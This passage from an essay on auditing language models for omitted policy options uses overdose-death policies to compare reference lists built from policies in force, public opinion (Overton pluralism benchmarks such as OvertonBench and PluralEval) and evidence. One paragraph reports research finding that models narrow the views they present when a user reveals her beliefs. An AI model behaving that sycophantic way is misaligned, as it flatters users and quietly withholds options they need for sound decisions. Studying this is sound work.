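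The analyst then merges duplicates, but it can be hard to decide which policies are duplicates. Portugal, Oregon and British Columbia have all decriminalised possession of small amounts of drugs. Portugal sends people to a regional commission that can steer them towards treatment or fine them. Oregon gave them a $100 ticket, which they could cancel by phoning a health line. In British Columbia the police offered information about services and imposed no penalty. A single row for "decriminalisation" would hide the kind of component that Dolowitz and Marsh warned borrowers about losing, while three rows would triple-count what many people regard as one idea. The example's option 9, which requires referral to a health or social service, fits Portugal well and the other two much less well.

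"In force" also needs a definition. Greece passed a law on take-home naloxone in 2023, but the programme could not start until a ministerial decree allowed it in 2025. The EUDA counts pilot projects as implementation in some of its totals. A yes-or-no record also leaves out scale. Of the four countries that provided clean needles in prisons in 2024, Spain did so in all of its prisons and Germany in only one, a women's prison, but both would be recorded as "yes". The EUDA urges caution in comparing countries on any one measure.

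Before scoring, the analyst removes options the asker cannot adopt. Some legal limits are clear. Criminal law in Canada is federal, for example, so a provincial minister cannot decriminalise heroin alone, and British Columbia needed an exemption from the federal government. Budget limits are less clear, and removing options as too expensive is the easiest way for an analyst's preferences to influence the list again. Removing options can raise coverage even when the answer hasn't changed, so it is safer to give a written reason for each removal and publish the score with and without it.

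The analyst then puts the question to the model many times, in several wordings, and records which options appear in each answer.

### Where the overdose options are in force

Option 6, enforcement against traffickers, takes little research to check because around 190 states are parties to the 1988 United Nations convention that obliges them to make trafficking a crime.

Supervised consumption rooms are rarer, but not unusual. The EUDA counted 108 in 2025, in 13 EU member states and Norway. Harm Reduction International (2025) puts the number of countries worldwide at 19, including the United Kingdom, whose first room opened in Glasgow that year. The two counts are inconsistent, because adding the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, the United States, Colombia and Sierra Leone to the EUDA's 14 countries gives at least 21. The two organisations presumably define a room differently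 or last checked at different times.

Switzerland introduced heroin-assisted treatment in 1994, for patients whom methadone and similar medicines had not stabilised. Meyer (2025), in *Procedimientos operativos y clínicos del tratamiento asistido con heroína en Suiza*, surveyed the 22 centres that now offer it. A Swiss doctor told Canada's parliament that there were 24 centres and more than 1,800 patients (openparliament.ca). *The Global State of Harm Reduction 2022* (Harm Reduction International, 2022) also lists Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom among western European countries with such treatment. Meyer (2025) mentions Canada as well, which makes at least eight countries.

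Portugal's decriminalisation took effect in 2001. Possessing up to about ten days' supply for personal use is still illegal there, but it is an administrative offence, while selling drugs remains a crime. *25 Years Of Drug Decriminalization In Portugal* (Sporer and Glover, 2026) argues from this experience that a country reduces harm only through long and careful work on services that bring drug users into treatment and give them medical and social help. If this is right, a list that includes only "decriminalise possession" leaves out most of what Portugal did.

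Sweden is the standard example of compulsory treatment. Under a 1988 law, an administrative court can order a person with a serious drug or alcohol problem into care for up to six months. Sweden also punishes drug use, not just possession. But the EUDA reports that it is one of five countries where people can buy naloxone over the counter, so Swedish policy as a whole is hard to place on the usual scale from strict to liberal.

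The search also found that eleven European countries reported drug checking services to the EUDA in 2025. The invented list lacked drug checking, but by this standard it belongs on the reference list. The minister's answer now covers 5 of the list's 11 rows. An analyst who had left drug checking out, by oversight or by preference, would have to add it.

### Policies that governments later reversed

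Oregon's voters decriminalised drug possession in 2020 through Measure 110, and state lawmakers made it a crime again in March 2024. Supporters of the reversal presented it as a necessary correction, but Webster (2026) opposes it in *Recriminalizing drugs won’t fix Oregon’s overdose crisis*. People still disagree about whether the measure increased deaths. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued that decriminalisation led to more deaths in Oregon and Washington. Aaron Brown replies in Reason's *Did decriminalizing drugs lead to more deaths in Washington and Oregon?* (2026) that Lehman overstates the evidence. Reason is a libertarian magazine, so both sides had a view on drug laws before they looked at the data.

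Comparing overdose deaths before and after a state changes its possession law would not settle whether the law affected them. Sporer and Glover report that nearly 70,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2025, down from nearly 108,000 at an earlier count. Deaths can evidently change a lot nationwide for reasons that have little to do with one state's law.

British Columbia offers a somewhat better comparison, with provinces that never decriminalised. *B.C. Decriminalization Results* (2026), from a Vancouver community news site, reports that the pilot cut police reports for possession by 39 percent. Overdose deaths fell no faster than in Ontario or Alberta. The province ended the pilot over concerns about drug use in public, which nobody had systematically counted. The policy seems to have achieved its most direct aim, which was to keep drug users away from the police. The three provinces differ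 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the policy had no effect on deaths. But it weakens the complaint that a model should have included decriminalisation for a minister who asked only about deaths.

A reversal alone is poor evidence that a policy failed, since governments drop policies for many reasons. Cortez Licona (2025), in *Keeping Harm Reduction Alive*, reports that Queensland became the first Australian state to ban drug checking, while New South Wales introduced it. A table with one row for Australia cannot show both policies. Georgia, in the Caucasus, closed all its commercial methadone and buprenorphine programmes and planned to move around 15,000 clients to remote state-run sites. A table that ticks each country that offers these treatments would still tick Georgia, because the state provides them.

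It is sensible to keep reversed policies on the reference list, with their start and end dates. A minister can learn from a policy that another government abandoned, which is much less politically damaging than repeating the experiment. Karamouzian and Kerr (2026) would probably say that this misses the main point. In *Canada Needs to Stop Flip-Flopping on Toxic Drug Policy*, they argue that Canada has plenty of ideas about overdoses but fails to follow through on them. If they are right, a steadier policy would help a Canadian minister more than a complete list would.

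### Weighting the score

Plain coverage counts a measure found in 95 countries the same as one found in eight. Weighted coverage lets common measures count for more:

weighted coverage = Σ w(i) over the options mentioned / Σ w(i) over the whole reference list

Here w(i) is the number of countries that use option *i*. Published worldwide counts exist for only some of the overdose options. Two come from Harm Reduction International's 2025 figures, and the count for naloxone comes from the same organization's *The Global State of Harm Reduction 2024* (2024). For heroin-assisted treatment, this section uses the eight countries named above.

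| Option | Countries | In the minister's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Methadone or buprenorphine treatment | 95 | Yes |
| Naloxone distribution | 34 | Yes |
| Supervised consumption rooms | 19 | No |
| Heroin-assisted treatment | 8 | No |

On these four rows, the answer's plain coverage is 2/4, or 50 percent. Its weighted coverage is (95 + 34) / (95 + 34 + 19 + 8) = 129/156, or 83 percent. The weighted figure is much higher because the options the answer leaves out are rare.

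If the list also includes enforcement against traffickers, which has a weight of 190, weighted coverage drops to 129/346, or 37 percent, because the answer left that out too. This one omission more than halves the score, even though ministers would already know about the measure. That is a serious weakness of weighting options by how common they are, since hearing about an option is often most useful when it is uncommon.

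Weighting by the logarithm of the number of countries softens the effect but is no less arbitrary. The two scores become 62 and 44 percent, because a measure adopted by 190 countries then weighs only two and a half times as much as one adopted by eight. Weighting by population is another option, since counting countries gives Luxembourg the same weight as Germany. It seems best to publish plain coverage first and use weights to check whether a model is missing common measures or only rare ones.

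### Comparing home with abroad

A minister usually knows what the home government already does, so it helps to calculate coverage separately for options in use at home and options in use only abroad.

Suppose the minister is Swedish. Prescribing limits are hard to compare between countries, so this comparison excludes them. Of the other nine options in the original table, Sweden uses six: naloxone, methadone or buprenorphine, residential treatment, public education, enforcement and compulsory treatment. The chatbot's answer includes four of these six (67 percent) and none of the three used only abroad, which are consumption rooms, heroin clinics and decriminalised possession. It therefore gives this minister only options that Sweden already uses.

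The gap doesn't prove that the model favours the status quo, because measures in use in Sweden also tend to be common elsewhere, and the model may be repeating what is common. To separate the two explanations, the analyst can compare how often one option appears in answers to askers from different countries. If heroin clinics appear in 60 of 100 answers to a Swiss minister and in 5 of 100 to an Austrian one, their rarity worldwide cannot explain the difference, since it is the same in both cases, and the model must be responding to the asker's country.

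The effects of language and country need separate tests, because a question in Swedish already hints at where the asker lives. To test the effect of country, a tester can ask the same question in German as a Swiss minister and as an Austrian one, changing only the country named, since Austria was not among the countries with heroin-assisted treatment in 2022. To test the effect of language, the tester can name Switzerland each time and ask in German, French and Italian, any of which a Swiss minister could plausibly use. If the three versions produce different lists, the language is responsible, or at least the translation is.

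Analysts will still disagree about how to interpret such a difference. Leaving heroin clinics off an Austrian minister's list may save the minister from considering an option that would require a change in the law. It may equally do what Lukes worried about and make the existing arrangements look like the only ones possible. Asking the model directly what other countries have done helps a little. If its answer includes heroin clinics, the minister could have learned of them, but only by asking Kristersson's question.

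### Partial precedents

The full procedure still appears to be a proposal. No well-known audit of language models has taken a list of policies in force around the world, recorded who uses each, and scored models' open answers against it. Some studies have done parts of this. Kirsten and colleagues compared models' answers with outside lists, but the lists were of chemists and other professionals on Wikipedia. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) came closer to an international comparison in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, many specific to one of 12 countries, and compared the answers with the top 40 pages of a web search and with Wikipedia in English and local languages.

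In that study, a program breaks each answer into factual claims and groups those that mean the same thing, so a claim about when Portugal changed its law would count as much as one about how the law works. An audit of options would need a further step to pick out courses of action. Other tests put policy choices to models directly. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, does this for homelessness in four cities, but the models choose among four given options and so cannot leave any out.

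The obstacle to judging a list this way is probably labour more than technology. Sending a model a question a thousand times takes little work, but checking the law on ten measures in fifty countries requires five hundred small pieces of research, some of which will be out of date by the following year.

### Adoption is not merit

Governments adopt bad policies, and sometimes many adopt the same one. More than thirty countries keep the death penalty for drug offences, more than have drug consumption rooms. If adoption were the only criterion, the reference list of policy options for reducing overdose deaths would have to include the death penalty and weight it more heavily than consumption rooms.

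The standard gives analysts no reason to leave the death penalty off a list for a minister whose country still executes people. Defenders can reply that the list only shows what exists and leaves the judging to the minister, but most analysts would still remove the option on human rights grounds. They would be right to, but they would be relying on a value that the standard was supposed to make unnecessary. They can at least do so openly, in a note that readers can dispute. The problem does not arise for a European minister, because analysts would already have removed the death penalty as illegal.

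Counting adopters has a further flaw, which statisticians call Galton's problem. If countries copy each other, their choices are not independent, and eight adoptions may reflect one decision and seven imitations. The article *Heroin-assisted treatment in Switzerland* reports that the Netherlands and Germany made comparable changes on the basis of the Swiss experience. The copying did some good in this case, because both countries tested the treatment themselves and, according to the article, got equally positive results. But an analyst can't tell from a count of countries whether they tested a policy, followed a fashion, or adopted it under pressure, as in the transfers Dolowitz and Marsh described. To find out whether a policy works, the analyst has to judge it by the trial results instead of the number of adopters.

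### Missing countries

Records are least complete where governments and researchers have the least money. In the 2024 edition of its table, Harm Reduction International has no data on any of ten measures for Angola, the Comoros or Eritrea. Eswatini has a cross in all ten columns, meaning that somebody checked and found none of the measures. If an analyst treats all four countries as having none, the number of countries counted for each measure will look like a total when it is only a minimum.

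Poor documentation is a bigger problem here than in most comparative research, because the models were trained on much the same documents used to compile the reference list. If a policy in Eritrea appears in no database and on few web pages, both the reference list and the model's answers will omit it. The model's coverage will then look higher than it is, and adding more European sources would not reveal the error.

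Comparing two independently compiled lists gives a rough estimate of how many measures are missing from both. Suppose one list contains 12 measures and the other 10, with 8 in common. If the compilers worked independently and each list was equally likely to include any measure, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one measure is missing from both. When compilers draw on the same reports, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low, so a few interviews with officials in poorly documented countries are probably more useful than a third database.

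### Whether a policy would work elsewhere

The paper by Rose that describes psychological closeness treats political values and resources as the main limits on what one country can learn from another. It also warns developing countries against the common mistake of studying what rich countries do now instead of what those countries did while they were becoming rich. A reference list of only current policies encourages this mistake, and the dates help to correct it. For a government with few clinics, an arrangement Portugal used decades ago may be more relevant than Portugal's current one.

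The Swiss doctor who gave evidence in Ottawa treats more than 200 patients with pharmaceutical heroin at his clinic in Basel, and he calculated that the same proportion in Toronto would be about 3,000. This gives a sense of scale, but it does not show that the treatment would work as well in a city where fentanyl, which is far stronger than heroin, has taken over much of the illegal market.

Heroin clinics should stay on the reference list despite these doubts, because Rose's last step addresses them. But the doubts do affect how harshly to judge a short answer. If a model can list only five options, including a measure the country could never staff means leaving out another. The analyst can therefore ask for ten options as well as five, and treat an option missing from both lists as a more serious omission than one missing only from the shorter list.

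### Ideas that no country has tried

In 1986, Bern opened what is usually considered the first officially approved drug consumption room. An audit using this standard in 1985 would not have listed such rooms, and a model that proposed one would have lost points for validity. Every policy in the overdose example was once untried too, and would have been treated the same way.

The problem is worse when all countries reject an option for the same reason. No government lets shops sell heroin to adults under licence, and the international drug treaties forbid it. Because the treaties also discourage governments from considering the idea, its absence from the world's laws is weak evidence of whether anyone has weighed it. Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago would have failed in the same way if every city in Indiana had depended on a single steel company.

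Party manifestos and think-tank proposals can fill part of this gap. The Manifesto Project has collected manifestos from more than fifty countries, and many of the texts are searchable. Its codes are too broad for an audit because they sort sentences into categories such as support for expanding the welfare state. An analyst would therefore have to read the passages on drugs. Many of these passages contain only promises to "get tough" or to "put health first", which are too vague to count as policy options.

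An analyst can include the manifesto of every party that won seats at the last election, which brings in ideas from all sides without anyone having to choose them. Think tanks don't stand for election, so there is no similar rule for deciding which to include. They are also most numerous where donors are rich, so their proposals would tilt the list towards American debates in particular. An analyst could limit these problems by including a think-tank proposal only if it names the law or budget that would have to change.

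Analysts should count proposals separately from policies in force, because proposals lack the proof of feasibility that justified using other countries' policies as the standard. They can report separate figures for options in force, options tried and dropped, and options only proposed. A model that includes most options in force but almost none that have only been proposed is a reliable guide to existing policy but a poor source of new ideas. Manifestos, however, contain only what parties thought worth putting to voters, who may be willing to consider many more options.

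## Judging a list by the range of views people hold

Voters may want policies that no official has ever approved, and a record of past policy leaves those out. In a democracy, officials act on the public's behalf, so it is odd to let their past choices determine which ideas are considered. If many people hold a reasonable view about how to prevent overdose deaths, a list of options for the minister should include it even if no government has acted on it.

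This standard also has practical advantages. Supporters of a proposal can ask a minister why she rejected it, but they have no decision to question if it was never on the list. Ministers also have to win elections, so they gain from knowing what people want even when they disagree with it. The standard largely satisfies Polsby, who accepted the study of outcomes that a significant number of people had wanted and failed to get. It can also include an idea that no country has tried, such as shops that sell heroin under licence, if enough voters favour it.

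### When a view counts as reasonable

This standard is usually called *Overton pluralism*, after Joseph Overton, an American think-tank executive who argued that politicians can safely support only ideas the public accepts at the time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) adapted his idea to AI in *Position*. They argue that exposure to varied ideas improves deliberation, and that training a model to fit an average human preference treats disagreement as noise.

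Their definition starts by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. A reasonable answer needs less support. Either there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add restrictions, for instance on safety grounds. The Overton window for a question *x* is the set of all reasonable answers:

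W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

A model *M* is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning its answer contains every view in the window and no others.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish this from a model that can adopt a particular perspective on request, and from one whose answers match how common each view is in a population. The last kind would suit a minister badly, though it may sound fairer. If it gave one view at a time, a view held by 10 percent of people would appear in one answer out of ten, and a minister who asked once would probably miss it.

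Under the definition, a view can qualify through evidence or popularity. Heroin-assisted treatment could therefore be in the Overton window even if few voters had heard of it. But surveying opinion is much easier than assessing evidence, and the main tests of Overton pluralism have relied on opinion alone.

The definition also gives no figure for "significant swaths". Wolfinger conceded a similar gap in the pluralists' rules for choosing important issues. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their answers, and then polling on whether the answers are reasonable, with some minimum level of support. They also warn that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, where a weak view appears equal to a strong one. To address this, they propose stating how much support or certainty each view has, but note that language models struggled to do so.

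### Asking people whether an answer represents them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first large test, OvertonBench, built from the ratings of 1,208 Americans. The participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Fifteen of the 60 questions were about political issues such as gun control and tariffs. The other 45 came from a collection of questions that people in many countries had asked chatbots, mostly about family, work, religion and personal values.

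For each of three questions, participants wrote a short answer, then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 on how well each represented their perspective. They then voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants. A program grouped people who had voted alike, choosing for each question the number of groups that kept them most distinct. Each group was treated as one view. An answer covered a view if the group's mean rating of that answer was at least 4, or "mostly represented".

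Coverage for one question is the share of views that the answer covers, with 1{...} equal to 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false:

coverage(M, x) = (1/|W(x)|) Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}, with the sum running over all views *y* in W(x)

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all *n* questions:

OvertonScore(M) = (1/n) Σ coverage(M, x), with the sum running over the questions

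A weighted version counts each view by the share of participants who hold it. On gun control, for example, the program found six views. Suppose an answer includes the view of the 61 percent of participants who want stricter laws and the mixed position held by another 5 percent, but none of the other four views. Its unweighted coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, while its weighted coverage is about 0.66.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.41 (DeepSeek V3). Only Gemma differed significantly from the average, so the ranking of the others means little. Even if a view counted as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score would be 0.687, which leaves almost a third of the views that no model covered. On the weighted version of the score, answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.524, higher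 than seven of the eight models.

The 15 political questions are closer to what a minister would ask, and models scored lower on them, from 0.22 to 0.36. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on these and DeepSeek V3 lowest, although DeepSeek V3 scored highest on the other 45. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used a model to grade three newer systems on the political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current chatbots.

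### What a low score means

OvertonBench scored seven of the eight models as covering none of the six views on gun control. The question was about stricter gun laws, so it is unlikely that all seven answers left out both stricter laws and the right to own guns. More likely, people found their own view among several others and rated the answer a 3. OvertonBench measures whether people feel represented, which takes more than a mention of their view, so a score of zero doesn't prove that an answer left anything out.

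*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of medical advice, supports this reading. It adapted the OvertonScore to clinical dilemmas with two possible recommendations, and checked whether a model's explanation at least mentioned the values in favour of each. Average coverage was 0.86. But two recommendations are much simpler to cover than the groups in OvertonBench, which averaged more than seven per question, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in scores comes from counting mentions.

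Another problem is that coverage counts every group equally, however small. The 1,208 participants each answered three of the 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each question. On gay conversion therapy, the program found 13 views among 61 participants. The published scores imply that two groups contained 50 of these people and that the other eleven contained one person each, though one person in 61 is hardly a significant swath of the population. An answer that satisfied only the two large groups had a coverage of 2/13, or 0.15.

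On the whole, the groups reflect real differences. Participants approved of 85 percent of the statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups. But an analyst who used the method for policy would need more people per question and a minimum group size, and should trust the weighted score more.

### Answers that seem neutral and omit most views

One benchmark question asked whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. In the version on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' poster, 49 participants wanted strict rules, 8 wanted companies left alone and 3 wanted regulation balanced against its economic cost. The answer from o4-mini argued for strict rules and satisfied only the 49. Llama 4 Maverick's answer recommended "a balanced approach" and satisfied only the 3. Both answers have an unweighted coverage of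 1/3, but their weighted coverage is 0.82 and 0.05 respectively.

(The paper's own results include a fourth group, apparently of one person, which lowers both unweighted scores to 0.25. One participant in 61 thus changes the score by a quarter.)

Llama's answer represented far fewer people than the other, though most readers would probably call it the more neutral of the two. Moderation is itself a position, and few participants held it. The same can happen when a minister asks about overdoses and a model recommends "a comprehensive strategy that balances public health and public safety". Two readers couldn't agree on a single policy option that recommendation contains, though nobody would object to it. It could easily pass companies' neutrality tests, which compare how a model treats opposing sides.

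Poole-Dayan and colleagues looked for this pattern across models using an earlier study, in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans which of two models' answers seemed more politically slanted. Across the seven models and 15 questions in both studies, models whose answers covered more views tended to seem less neutral (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was -0.41). The model with the widest coverage, o4-mini, ranked as the second most slanted in the earlier study.

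Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off between coverage and perceived neutrality. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The carbon example is better evidence because it shows how an answer can seem neutral despite low coverage. People judge slant by which side an answer favours, and an answer can avoid favouring either side by including very little of both.

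### Asking people what they expect

When Wingate and colleagues built AllFaith, their benchmark on religion, in May 2026, they instead asked people whether they would expect the answer to a question to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. They began with 343 questions that don't mention religion but to which it might be relevant, such as how to forgive someone. They then had 1,125 Americans each rate ten of the questions on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes").

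The researchers then kept the 150 questions on which the models' behaviour differed most from people's expectations, and asked 27 models each question once. Any mention of religion earned full marks, even a suggestion to pray or see a rabbi. The mean score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

The questions were selected for their mismatch, so a large gap was certain. Suppose an analyst tried 343 policy questions on a model, kept the 150 where it most often left out the police, and reported that it rarely mentions the police. That would be accurate for the 150 questions but a poor guide to the rest. The questions had also been filtered earlier, when a model picked them out of real chats with instructions to keep only those where a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality.

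Even without the final selection, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was weak, at 0.257 across all 343 questions, so models don't seem to bring up religion where people most expect it. But people's ratings averaged about 3, or "maybe", in every category, and a strong correlation is difficult when ratings vary so little.

The survey also asked about conversation "between two ordinary people", not about chatbots. People can expect a neighbour to bring up God but prefer that a chatbot didn't. Wingate and colleagues conclude that people broadly recognise religion as relevant, because non-religious participants also gave moderate ratings. But those participants may have based their ratings on what they know their neighbours talk about.

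The question "How old is the universe?" shows that an answer can be accurate and still fall far short of what people expect. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' expectation of religious content was 0.65 and the models' score was 0. Wingate and colleagues print an answer that gives the age as about 13.8 billion years, and they criticise it for leaving out creation narratives and young-earth creationism. By Sorensen and colleagues' definitions, however, the question has a correct answer, so there is no range of reasonable answers to cover. A model could mention, without endorsing them, that some religions have other teachings, but it would then be answering a question about belief that the user hadn't asked.

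The other printed example is more persuasive. A user who has made many mistakes in the past year asks what to do, and the model recommends lists, apologies and a personal rulebook. Religious traditions have long-established teachings on repentance and forgiveness that many people would find useful. Still, the score of zero is doubtful, because the answer suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", which the model grader apparently did not count as a religious leader.

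The paper is also inconsistent about where the omissions are worst. It lists grief and happiness among the higher-scoring themes in one passage and among the lowest-scoring in another, which weakens its claim that models neglect religion most in practical situations. The low overall rate is more reliable. For a policy audit, it would be better to ask people what they want a minister to consider, and to keep all the questions.

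### Views taken from online arguments

Surveys are slow, so a test can instead use opinions people have already published. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, built a test called PluralEval from about 1,200 threads in Reddit forums on economics, politics and everyday moral disputes. A program splits the comments into single opinions and groups those that match. A language model then checks which groups' opinions an answer expresses.

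Researchers found that models gave less room to opposing views when the prompt revealed what the user believed, an example of what is called sycophancy. A minister who mentions that she prefers to treat drugs as a health problem may therefore get a list with less about enforcement, and is unlikely to notice because the list looks sensible. An audit should ask the model each question both with and without a stated belief.

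Stated beliefs also made judgements of public opinion less accurate. In a follow-up test that Mundada and colleagues describe in their reply to reviewers, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4 percent of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent after one that revealed a belief.

One of those reviewers objected that PluralEval pools several answers before it measures coverage, whereas a user normally sees only one. If five answers each contain a different two of ten views, their pooled coverage is 100 percent, but each answer covers only 20 percent. The grading model also agreed with human raters in only 80 of 100 test cases. It mostly erred by accepting opinions that were related but different, so real coverage is probably lower than reported. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, which limits how well their arguments represent the public's views.

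Another reviewer asked for evidence that higher scores match what people perceive as a wider range of views. Mundada and colleagues answered that raters would first have to know all the views in a thread. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking people only whether their own view is represented. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), Majer and colleagues compared models' output with an equally large sample of human book reviews, which shows how much coverage people themselves achieve. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether a score of 0.4 is poor or about as high as anyone could expect.

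These scores also don't help a minister directly. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticizes studies of Overton pluralism for not discussing which topics models include or exclude. An average of 0.4 doesn't show whether the same views are missing every time, so an analyst needs the mention rate of each view as well.

### Pairing coverage with validity

Validity should be measured alongside coverage for views, as it should for policy options. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Wu and Bodhwani review 70 works in and around this field and argue that, without a check on validity, a model could seem more pluralistic by adding views that nobody holds. They also recommend merging paraphrases so that a model can't get credit for the same view twice.

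OvertonBench reports only coverage, so an answer that satisfied all six groups on gun control and also included four positions that no participant held would score a perfect 1.0. That answer would fail Sorensen and colleagues' definition, because M(x) = W(x) requires both coverage and validity to equal 1.

Suppose a model gives the minister 20 measures against overdose deaths, and nine of them are on the original ten-item reference list. Its coverage is 0.9 and its validity 0.45. The five-item answer has a coverage of 0.5 and a validity of 1. PluralEval can combine the two measures into a single figure, F1, which is 2 × coverage × validity / (coverage + validity). F1 is 0.60 for the long answer and 0.67 for the short one, even though the long one contains four more options from the reference list. An analyst concerned about omissions should keep coverage and validity separate.

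A list may have low validity because it includes a real policy that the people surveyed didn't know about, rather than one the model made up. Checking the extra item against policies in force elsewhere will usually show whether it is real.

### Training models to cover more views

Developers can use a measure of coverage to train models. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained several small open models this way. For each prompt, the model writes a batch of answers. A program scores each answer mainly by the share of reference views it covers, with smaller rewards for keeping its views distinct and following a set layout. The program matches each view in an answer to at most one reference view, so a single vague sentence can't earn credit for several. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

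Without the reward for distinct views, the answers kept getting longer as the model added text that could produce extra matches. Wu and Bodhwani's validity measure should catch this padding.

On an adapted version of OvertonBench graded by a model, Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 when the prompt told it to give a range of views. After training, it scored 0.428 without that instruction, close to the 0.441 that the much larger GPT-5.4 scored with the instruction alone. People who use a large model can get much of this benefit by asking for a range of views themselves, if they think to do so.

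This kind of judgment depends heavily on the reference views. Fu and colleagues took theirs from a dataset written by a language model and later reviewed by people, so the training may partly have taught small models to reproduce the range of opinion that another model generated. If that model tended to leave out police measures, the small models would learn to leave them out too, and a test built on similar data would not reveal the omission.

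Wider coverage may also reduce accuracy. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for producing a set of plausible answers to medical and factual questions. This training recovered correct alternatives that standard training had missed, but models trained to give one answer were still right more often with their first choice. That loss of accuracy matters more to someone who needs a diagnosis than to a minister who has asked for options and will choose among them.

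### Four opinion groups on overdose deaths

To apply this standard to the invented minister's answer, suppose an analyst surveys 1,000 adults in the minister's country. The survey asks what the government should do, because people asked only for their opinion of drug users may not name a policy. Participants vote on each other's proposals and fall into four groups based on their votes. Each group rates the minister's answer, which listed naloxone, methadone or buprenorphine, residential treatment, public education and prescribing limits.

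| Group | Share | What its members want | Mean rating | Covered at 4 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat addiction as an illness | 42% | Naloxone, methadone or buprenorphine, public education | 4.3 | Yes |
| Go after the dealers | 31% | Enforcement against traffickers, prescribing limits, compulsory treatment | 2.4 | No |
| Get people off drugs | 18% | Residential treatment, compulsory treatment | 4.0 | Yes |
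| Stop punishing users | 9% | Consumption rooms, decriminalised possession | 2.1 | No |

The answer covers two of the four groups, so its coverage is 0.50. The weighted figure is 0.42 + 0.18, or 0.60. The two groups it omits would move policy in opposite directions, so a reader looking for political slant might well find none.

Other reasonable rules give different results. If a group counts as covered whenever the answer mentions at least one of its measures, the second group is covered too, because the answer includes limits on prescribing, and coverage rises to 0.75. If the analyst also counts only views that at least 10 percent of the public supports, the last group is excluded and coverage rises to 1.0. The analyst should choose these rules before seeing the answers and publish the results under more than one of them.

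It also helps to measure coverage by option instead of by group. Together, the four groups want nine different measures, and the answer lists five of them, so its coverage is 5/9. The missing four are enforcement, compulsory treatment, consumption rooms and decriminalised possession. This list of missing measures is more useful to a minister than any of the group scores, and it doesn't depend on how people feel about the answer's tone.

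Some critics think any list of views leaves out too much. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such lists go out of date as circumstances change and separate opinions from the social positions that produce them. It proposes that models answer from particular roles instead. For overdoses, these could include a paramedic, a bereaved parent and a shopkeeper next door to a clinic. Answering from these roles might well bring up measures that a survey misses, but the model would be guessing what such people think, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that a plausible invented persona is no substitute for a real respondent.

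### Options the public has never heard of

Nobody in the survey's four groups proposed heroin-assisted treatment or drug checking, perhaps because few people knew they existed. Both are on the reference list drawn from other countries' policies. An option the public has never heard of can't count as missing, so a model could leave out both and still have 100 percent coverage.

A larger sample would not solve this. Wu and Bodhwani note that people cannot choose a view that nobody has shown them, and that training on their choices cannot recover options that the survey never elicited. Lukes would add that a standard built on what people currently want treats their acceptance of the status quo as a free choice. The problem could also get worse if voters increasingly learn about policy from chatbots, because the options that chatbots leave out would become less familiar and later surveys would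 find even fewer people who miss them.

The standard is also limited by who is surveyed. All of OvertonBench's participants were American, so a Swedish minister would need a Swedish survey. Wu and Bodhwani found only four works on Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none compared countries or groups within a population. Drug users are a small part of any national sample, so their views could easily fall below a 10 percent threshold, even though the policy affects them most.

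An analyst can reduce the problem of unfamiliar options by informing people before asking for their views. Ireland did something like this in 2023, when a citizens' assembly on drug use heard from specialists and people with direct experience before voting on recommendations. Members of such an assembly can support heroin clinics even if they hadn't heard of them before it began. But the organisers decide which specialists speak and which measures they describe, so the assembly's list still depends partly on expert judgement about what is worth considering.

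## Judging a list by evidence and expert opinion

A good adviser doesn't list every measure that somebody has tried or wants to try. If two measures would prevent most of the deaths, a list of twenty makes those two harder to find, and a minister with half an hour to read it may pick something cheap and familiar instead. Leaving out measures that don't work is also useful and, like a doctor not mentioning bloodletting to patients, doesn't amount to hiding an option.

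By this standard, a list should contain the options that the best available evidence supports, and an omission counts against a model only if the missing option would probably have helped. It doesn't matter how many countries use an option or how many voters have heard of it.

### Turning evidence into a reference list

An analyst can start from systematic reviews, which use a stated method to gather all the studies on a question and judge them together. Many reviewers then use the GRADE system to rate how certain the findings are, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias or small samples.

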